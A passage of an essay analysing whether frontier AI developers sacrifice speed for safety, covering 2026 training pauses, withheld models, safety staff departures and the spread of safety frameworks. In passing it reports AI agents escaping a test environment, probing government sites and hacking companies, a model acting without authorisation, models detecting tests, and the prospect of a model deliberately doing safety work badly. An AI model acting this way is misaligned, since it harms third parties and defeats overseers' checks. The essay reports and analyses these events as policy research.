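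The second pause came on 25 September and covered the training of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI gave no date for resuming. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that a pause should work this way, with developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard instead of waiting for a fixed period. The drawback is that the company decides when it has met the standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

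By November, despite the September pause, OpenAI had an unreleased model that predicted text better than any model it sold. OpenAI had either trained it before the pause or resumed work soon enough to finish it afterwards.

### The model OpenAI did not release

A few days into the September pause, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected in October. Internal tests had found problems with the model's safety and alignment, and with how it handled tasks without proper authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of a developer withholding a nearly finished model because of its test results.

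OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of GPT-6.1. It scored 5.2 points higher than the original Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released.

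Anthropic used those weeks to release Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI had already lost the sole lead it won with Astra before GPT-6.1 was due, because Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, had drawn level with Astra. Withholding GPT-6.1 did not cause that tie, but OpenAI may have missed a chance to move ahead again. The two companies were still tied in late November.

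This comes close to the episode described in the first section, in which a developer gives up time while a rival is close, uses that time for safety work that changes what it releases, and is still at the front afterwards. The safety work is the weakest part of the match, because customers can't tell how much of the time since September went into fixing the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with improvements in professional work, coding, computer use and efficiency. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for its ability to improve AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In August, the possibility of a Critical rating had slowed development, but by November a model with that rating was on sale. This could be because the safeguards had caught up with the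 model or because OpenAI had become used to the danger.

OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers calling for a slowdown and from its own researchers. Freedman thought more of the researchers would have left without the August pause. A developer that slows down under pressure may still make the world safer, but the slowdown is weaker evidence of what it would do once the pressure eased.

### Anthropic's six weeks

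In his 30 November essay, published eleven weeks after he called for the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

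Anthropic took several other steps at the same time, which Rojas (2026) described in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*:

- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run frontier models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens more for the indefinite future.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.
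- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

This case stands out because no incident triggered it. OpenAI had obvious reasons to stop after its models attacked another company, and pausing helped protect its reputation. Anthropic had no new scandal to answer for, was tied for first place, and had been a public company for eleven days.

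Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial," and it is about two-fifths of the median lead in Epoch's data. The delay may also set Anthropic back further than it once would have. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. At the usual rate of progress, six weeks adds about 1.6 points on Epoch's index. That is well within the margin of error, so outsiders may not be able to see the delay in the scores even if it is a real sacrifice.

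The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay. Even if the 100 employees return to their old jobs after six weeks, Anthropic will have added more than eleven person-years of safety work. If they stay, the extra safety work will continue after the delay ends, and the transfer will be harder to reverse quietly than a training schedule.

### What a 14-day wait does

During the two-week waiting period, Anthropic's researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait. Research therefore continues, and they lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, they do 14 days' worth of work during the wait, measured at the old model's pace, instead of 16.8. They can then make up the missing 2.8 days' worth in a little over two days with the new model.

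The effect builds up over several generations of models, because each late model also delays whatever is built with it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a model of AI progress developed by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei recommends for legislation, delayed it by 126 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. By this estimate, even the 60-day wait would gain at most about a third of that.

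Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. After Amodei's first essay, he had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, he decided 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumes, optimistically, that a runaway process of AI building better AI would still take six generations of Claude. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

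Häggström also quotes Amodei, who introduced the wait as a "first small step" that Anthropic will adopt "as an experiment." Amodei describes all of the company's new measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time." Anthropic had not revised its Responsible Scaling Policy since July, so the measures were not part of its binding rules when he announced them, and the company can end the experiment at any time without breaking a promise.

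After the February rewrite, several critics wanted Anthropic to stop promising more than it could be sure of doing. Describing a measure as an experiment is one way to do that, but it also means nobody else can plan around the measure. A rival considering whether to slow down too would want to know that Anthropic would still be waiting six months later.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, praised the direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A delay by a single company could not achieve that. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended the limited steps with a rough calculation: if Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it leads and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would lower the odds, so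 it should go as slowly as it can without falling behind. The disagreement is largely about those two numbers. If both were close to 10 percent, which company leads would matter much less than stopping development altogether.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real. Developers pretrain large models only occasionally and spend the months in between refining them. If Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run, it might have had little reason to start another before January. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed a run planned for November, so the delay was real if his account is accurate. Embedded evaluators could check it, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Until they report on the schedule, the announcement is good evidence that the company moved staff and restricted some uses of its models, but weaker evidence that it lost six weeks.

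### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, to $106.45. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before and were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement.

Investors clearly did not punish the company. That matters because shareholder pressure is one of the main reasons to expect a listed developer to become less careful. But it doesn't show that investors rewarded caution. The shares had been swinging widely since the listing, and other news may have moved them that day. Investors may also have reasoned that the delay wouldn't affect any product already on sale, or that a company able to wait six weeks must be confident about its position. A delay that forced Anthropic to miss a sales forecast would be a harder test.

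### The cases compared

| Case | Was the developer in front? | What it held back | How long | What its main rival did | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022–23 | Ahead of public models | Release | About a year | OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Behind |
| OpenAI: GPT-4, 2022–23 | Yes | Release | About seven months | Anthropic kept Claude private | Ahead for a year |
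| Anthropic: Mythos, February–June 2026 | Probably | General release | About four months | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro | Roughly tied |
| OpenAI: Astra, August 2026 | Not in public | Release, some training and internal use | Two weeks for some training, longer for the rest | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI: September 2026 pause and GPT-6.1 Astra | Roughly tied | Training, and one model's release | Training: undisclosed. Next Astra release: 17 November | Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Tied |
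| Anthropic: next model, November 2026 | Tied | Pretraining, releases and some internal use | At least six weeks | OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet known |

The first Claude is the only case in which the cautious developer came out clearly behind, and OpenAI was already working on a better model at the time. Anthropic lost most of its lead by holding back Mythos but stayed level with its competitors. OpenAI's delays in 2026 lasted weeks and did it no visible harm. A leading developer therefore seems able to pause for a few weeks without falling behind, but a four-month pause can use up its whole lead. Karnofsky's Magma has a lead of at least six months, but since GPT-4 no developer has held back a model for that long and still been ahead when it released it.

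These cases may make caution look like less of a setback than it is, because companies choose when to pause and are more likely to do so when they have less to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed down within months of each other in 2026. RogerDearnaley thought OpenAI had lost about as much time in the autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, the two companies have not yet tested what happens when one pauses for long and the other keeps going at full speed.

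### Release, internal use and training

Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to reduce the action risk at the centre of the deployment problem. Magma worries about a system with unintended goals, which can do harm from inside the company that built it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

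| What the developer holds back | Main danger it reduces | What it gives up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public release | Misuse by customers | Sales and public ranking | Release dates |
| Its own use of a model | Harm from inside the company, and AI speeding up AI research | Research speed | Very little |
| A training run | Theft or loss of control of a more capable model | Progress on the next generation | Very little |

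A developer can keep its best model from customers and still develop new models at full speed. It might even go faster, because it can use the withheld model, and the computing power that customers would have used, to build the next one. Amodei's account of the Mythos delay concerns outside access to the models and does not suggest that Anthropic's own researchers had to wait. METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, and a delay that applies only to customers does not reduce that help.

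The holds of 2022 and the spring of 2026 restricted only the models' release. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's measures in November also restricted training and internal work. These later cases were shorter than the Mythos delay, but they are stronger evidence of caution because the companies slowed some of the research that their competitive position depends on.

The new limits also favour safety research over capability research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to its secure systems first, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research that makes models more capable. If a new model is trustworthy enough to help, its developer can use it to improve safeguards during those two weeks, much as Magma uses its lead. But the developer has to rely on a model it has barely tested, and a model with unintended goals could do its safety work badly on purpose.

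Anthropic must also decide which research counts as improving capabilities, which is not always clear, as the debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback showed. A project to make Claude more reliable on long tasks might count as either capabilities or safety research, and competitive pressure would give the company a reason to call it safety.

Restraint inside a company is hard for outsiders to verify. Customers notice when a model is late, but they can't see which model an Anthropic researcher is using or whether a training run has begun. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It will make that judgement itself, with OpenAI's latest model already on sale and a stronger one in reserve.

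## What departing staff report

People who have worked at a developer know things that outsiders can't check, such as how managers react when a safety measure could delay a launch. Those who leave are usually freer to talk about it. But they tend to mix what they saw with predictions about what the company will do, which deserve less weight.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 after his disagreements with the company's leadership reached what he called a "breaking point." He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had some direct evidence for this, since OpenAI never gave his team the computing power it had promised.

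That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. He couldn't say why each had gone, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

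Miles Brundage, whose team worked on policies to prepare the company and society for AGI, left in October 2024, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI has since closed a third safety-related team, as The Next Web reported:

| Team | Purpose | Dissolved | What its leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more intelligent than people | May 2024 | Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned |
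| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and society for AGI | October 2024 | Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI to its stated mission | February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist," then left |

A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company was merging safety with research. It said this would give safety a more direct role in "key model, product and launch decisions." The merger may do that, but the head of a separate safety team can object to a launch without answering to the people who built the model. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left the same summer. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's heads of safety leave.

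### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Until 2026, most public criticism by departing staff was about OpenAI. On 8 September that year, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

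Coxon's claims to Axios the next day were narrower. He said in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had seen models routinely recognise when someone was testing them. He also described sometimes seeing "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among colleagues, which he thought helped people justify pushing ahead.

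Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and not on safety, so he may have missed a good deal. Gizmodo noted that he also acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets. His account is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had already become less careful, but better evidence of how people there explain the race to themselves.

Anthropic had not officially responded when The Next Web covered the resignation. It later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Its employees said much more. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads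 another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei had written in an essay published the day before that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concluded that the two men had only ever disagreed about who should be in control, not about the danger.

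Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon and explained his decision three days after Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high." OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe partly through luck.

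Benton was closer to the safety work than Coxon, so his judgement that companies spend too little on it carries more weight. But he did not name a project that Anthropic had refused to fund or a test it had cut short. Either example would have let outsiders judge how much competition had affected the company's decisions.

### The man who wrote OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was unusually well placed to see how the company releases its products. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

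Robinson, who worked at OpenAI, reported that the company rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care. His broader criticism was of iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A company can apologise for an offensive answer and fix the filter, but it may not be able to put things right after an agent breaks into another company's computers. Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

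He wrote that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, in a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He faulted how the company worked instead, which would be harder to correct by replacing a few people.

OpenAI answered that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had a better reply in its September pause and its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, both shortly before the essay appeared. The pause fits Robinson's description, because it came only after agents had probed government websites. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because OpenAI found the model's faults before customers had it.

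### How good intentions can make a company less cautious

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a safety-focused company could become less careful even if its people sincerely want to do good. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026.

The reasoning starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to develop AI responsibly. If so, the world is safer with Anthropic in front, and anything that threatens its lead looks like a threat to safety. A precaution that slows the company down then has to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models by enough to outweigh the chance that someone less careful takes the lead. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

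Whether a precaution is worth the risk of losing the lead depends heavily on the company's opinion of its rivals. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does, the figures a LessWrong commenter used to defend Anthropic's limited slowdown. A precaution with a 15 percent chance of losing Anthropic the lead is then worth taking only if it improves the odds under Anthropic's leadership by more than 3.5 percentage points. If Anthropic instead gave its rivals a 75 percent chance, an improvement of 0.9 points would be enough. In general, if q is the chance of losing the lead and d is the difference between the chances of things going well under Anthropic and under a rival, the precaution has to add more than qd/(1 − q).

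Anthropic has to estimate d itself, and Zarkesh thinks it has an incentive to estimate too high, because it would find it harder to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds if its competitors were fairly responsible. Individual employees have a similar incentive, since people who took the job to do good find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh admits to not seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" suggests the same tendency.

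Distrust of this kind could also make other companies less cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer safety precautions when its rival would hate to lose. If OpenAI were ahead and believed that Anthropic saw an OpenAI victory as a disaster, it would have more reason to hurry.

Zarkesh sees the effect in Anthropic's shift from staying near the frontier to pushing it forward, and eventually to regarding progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh also cites the end of the promise to pause and Anthropic's handling of zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store what business customers ask its models. Stored requests can help a company investigate misuse. Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement but then kept it, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. These public decisions have more than one possible cause, and Karnofsky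 gives other reasons for dropping the promise to pause.

If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic should be more willing to lose revenue than time. Amodei's list of nine sacrifices fits this, since only the Mythos delay lost the company time against its rivals. The pretraining delay Anthropic announced on 30 November doesn't fit, because the company was level with OpenAI and had no lead to spare. But even if Anthropic is very reluctant to lose time, it may still accept a short delay.

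Zarkesh published the letter four days before that announcement and updated it the day after. In it, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices," including the delay, the transfer of researchers to safety work and the use of embedded evaluators. Zarkesh also praises its alignment research, its precedents on transparency, its work on regulation and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. But Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic has made the world better off, because it pushed the frontier forward, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helped Chinese companies that trained their models on Claude's answers.

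Much of this took shape in the three months after Zarkesh left Anthropic, during hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists. Those conversations may have corrected an insider's bias or replaced it with the views of people who were already critical. Amodei concedes the acceleration but thinks Anthropic's record justifies it.

### Who speaks and who doesn't

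People who resign over safety are more worried about it than the average employee. This matters most at Anthropic, where, according to Zarkesh, "not many people leave." Low turnover could mean that most staff think the company is careful enough, or that they disagree but like their colleagues or want to keep their shares.

Shares can also affect what people say, because someone who leaves with valuable shares has a financial reason to be gentler about the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public and said it had never enforced them. Those terms may explain some of the silence around the early departures. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he gave up money to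 go, though he still owned part of OpenAI.

Current employees also have their jobs to consider. Bot Mutiny relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no reported connection to Robinson's exit, but news of them may have made the researchers' colleagues more careful about what they said.

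The public also reads more into some resignation letters than their writers intended. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, about two weeks before the company gave up its promise to pause. According to VKTR, he told colleagues he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." That is too general to show which decisions troubled him, and he was writing about himself as well as the company. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

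A survey of current staff would be less skewed than any of this evidence, especially if it included a question about whether a deadline had ever shortened a safety test. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts is only a loose substitute. It covered machine learning researchers in general, whose typical estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not far from what many people in his field believed four years earlier, but the survey can't show how AI companies behave under pressure.

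### Where careful people go

Other OpenAI staff, including Leike, have followed Anthropic's founders to the company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had also led alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He left about six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up that Lilian Weng, another of OpenAI's safety leaders, had also joined. Anthropic has also attracted safety-minded people from outside the industry, including Karnofsky and Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

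Staff move in more than one direction. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, went from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Benton went to METR. Some exits have little to do with safety. Tech Brew (2026) reports that xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February 2026 with friendly farewells, though Elon Musk suggested he had pushed them out.

These are individual cases, so they can't show how many careful people each company has gained or lost. They do point to a problem with Amodei's account of recruitment. When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic and explains why, OpenAI learns that its practices are putting people off, but it also loses someone who would have argued for better ones. If this happens often, one company ends up with most of the cautious staff, and the others have fewer people to object to a risky launch. That would do more harm than good if any of the leading developers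 could cause a catastrophe. Zarkesh adds that shared biases are particularly hard to notice in a company full of intelligent, well-meaning people who think alike.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 counts against the bleakest version of this. It had been losing safety leaders for more than two years, yet it paused training twice and withheld GPT-6.1. Either enough cautious people remained, or public pressure and the hacking incidents pushed the company towards some of the caution that its former staff might have urged.

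### Whether to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to quit frontier AI companies. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also recalled once persuading himself that the dangers of his own work were remote. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the employees he is addressing, but he can also offer them another place to work.

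Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, because employees have far more information and resources than the public. Staying also gives them some power over their employer, since only current employees can threaten to resign. Pressure from OpenAI's own researchers was one reason to expect its August pause. Many of Benton's former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but also fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

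Whether to leave depends partly on the job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, a company loses someone who makes its models more capable, which may slow AI development slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may go just as fast with weaker safeguards, though leaving may still be worth it if the researcher can achieve more outside. Benton thinks he can. He expects little political support for slowing AI down while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. He hopes METR can help outsiders see this, though its evaluators will still need the companies to give them access.

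Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of those who stayed had accepted the race and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they could. In his resignation post, he asked them to consider calling for "different conditions," which they could do without leaving. Hubinger and Marks had already shown that senior staff could speak bluntly and keep their jobs. A company would struggle to replace hundreds of researchers who made the same demand together, though it can replace one who resigns in protest. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI down.

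## How rivals responded to the cautious developer

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the July letter, so worry about the pace of AI had spread well beyond one company. How much Anthropic contributed to that is harder to tell. Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that, by operating carefully, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. For that to be true, Anthropic must have made its rivals more careful, and by enough to offset any speed that competition with it has added.

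### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace, because each company's first one has a publication date. Anthropic published its own in September 2023.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The British government had asked developers for such policies that autumn |
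| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul AI summit, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The deadline that companies accepted in Seoul |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, finished in August 2025 | 17 and 23 | The Seoul deadline, then new EU rules |

OpenAI provides the strongest evidence that rivals imitated Anthropic. It published its framework within three months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), when no law or international agreement required it to, and used the same basic design of tests, risk levels and matching safeguards. But OpenAI was also subject to other influences. The British government had asked leading developers to describe their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. METR had helped Anthropic with the RSP and was encouraging other companies to write something similar. OpenAI also employed many people who worried about the same dangers,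 so it might have written a framework without Anthropic's example.

The deadline set at the Seoul summit in May 2024 explains why Meta and xAI published safety frameworks better than competition for staff and reputation does. At that summit, 16 companies, including all five in this comparison, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published one a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft the same month. Meta had already released its Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, without a framework. If competition for staff and reputation influenced Meta during the 17 months before it published, the effect was slow.

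Anthropic may still have influenced Meta indirectly. Governments found it easier to ask for frameworks in Seoul because a few companies had already written them, and lawmakers later asked for them too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. The EU's code of practice also calls for a framework, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter about three weeks before it finished its own. Meta refused to sign the code. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further than the two state laws and require regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

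The best version of the race-to-the-top argument is probably that a careful company shows a practice is workable, the companies most like it follow, and the law then compels the rest. On this account, competition alone isn't enough, because the companies that most need to change respond to it last.

The legal minimum is low, however. Both state laws let each company decide most of what goes in its framework. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its November revenue, Anthropic earned that much about every seven minutes.

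Anthropic's rivals also influenced Anthropic. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did, and a year later Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The companies' frameworks now resemble each other partly because Anthropic's became more like the others.

### Practices that cost more

Writing a framework takes staff time but need not delay anything, so adopting one shows little willingness to sacrifice. Biological safeguards are a harder test of that. Anthropic first applied its strictest ones to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI put comparable safeguards on its ChatGPT agent that July, after deciding it could not rule out a similar danger.

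OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic when it added precautions two months later, because the two companies' models had reached similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI's own framework required precautions at that point. Rivals don't seem to have matched Anthropic's strictness. Amodei complained that competitors use Anthropic's filters as a selling point for their own products, which would make no sense if their filters blocked as much.

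Embedded evaluators spread even faster, at least on paper. Amodei proposed them in an essay on 12 September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours. Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry.

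The six companies have since agreed to something less demanding. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor may see only what a company prepares for the audit, while an embedded evaluator with an employee's access can look beyond that material. Rivals may therefore have adopted an easier substitute for what Amodei proposed.

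It is also hard to credit Anthropic alone for that autumn's agreement, because OpenAI had its own reason to change, apart from Anthropic's example. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally," and that he was already talking to White House officials about pacing.

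In the clearest recent case of imitation, Anthropic followed OpenAI. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to do the same. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind."

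That took 12 days, and Kaplan gave the reason himself. Pachocki had linked to Amodei's September essay when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent. These exchanges support the idea that leading developers can prompt each other to improve their safety practices, but not that Anthropic has to be in front for this to happen, because OpenAI set the example while the two were level.

CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed," still thinks the company has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

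### The charge that Anthropic speeds everyone up

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first." They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

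According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers charged that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charges mainly concern Anthropic's honesty and its pursuit of power, and a company could be guilty of all three without affecting how fast OpenAI or Google works. The signatories want very different things. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would probably destroy civilisation, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it isn't evidence of a shared view about acceleration. Some signatories have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin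 co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI on safety in 2025.

One argument that Anthropic accelerates its rivals follows from the racing models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the average gap between the two best of n teams is µ/(n + 1). Adding Anthropic to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI shrinks the leader's average lead from µ/5 to µ/6, a loss of one sixth. If the rivals hate to lose, the leader has to cut its precautions by about as much. The newcomer's good intentions make no difference in this model. But the model also leaves out recruitment, published safety research and new laws, through which Anthropic says it makes others more careful.

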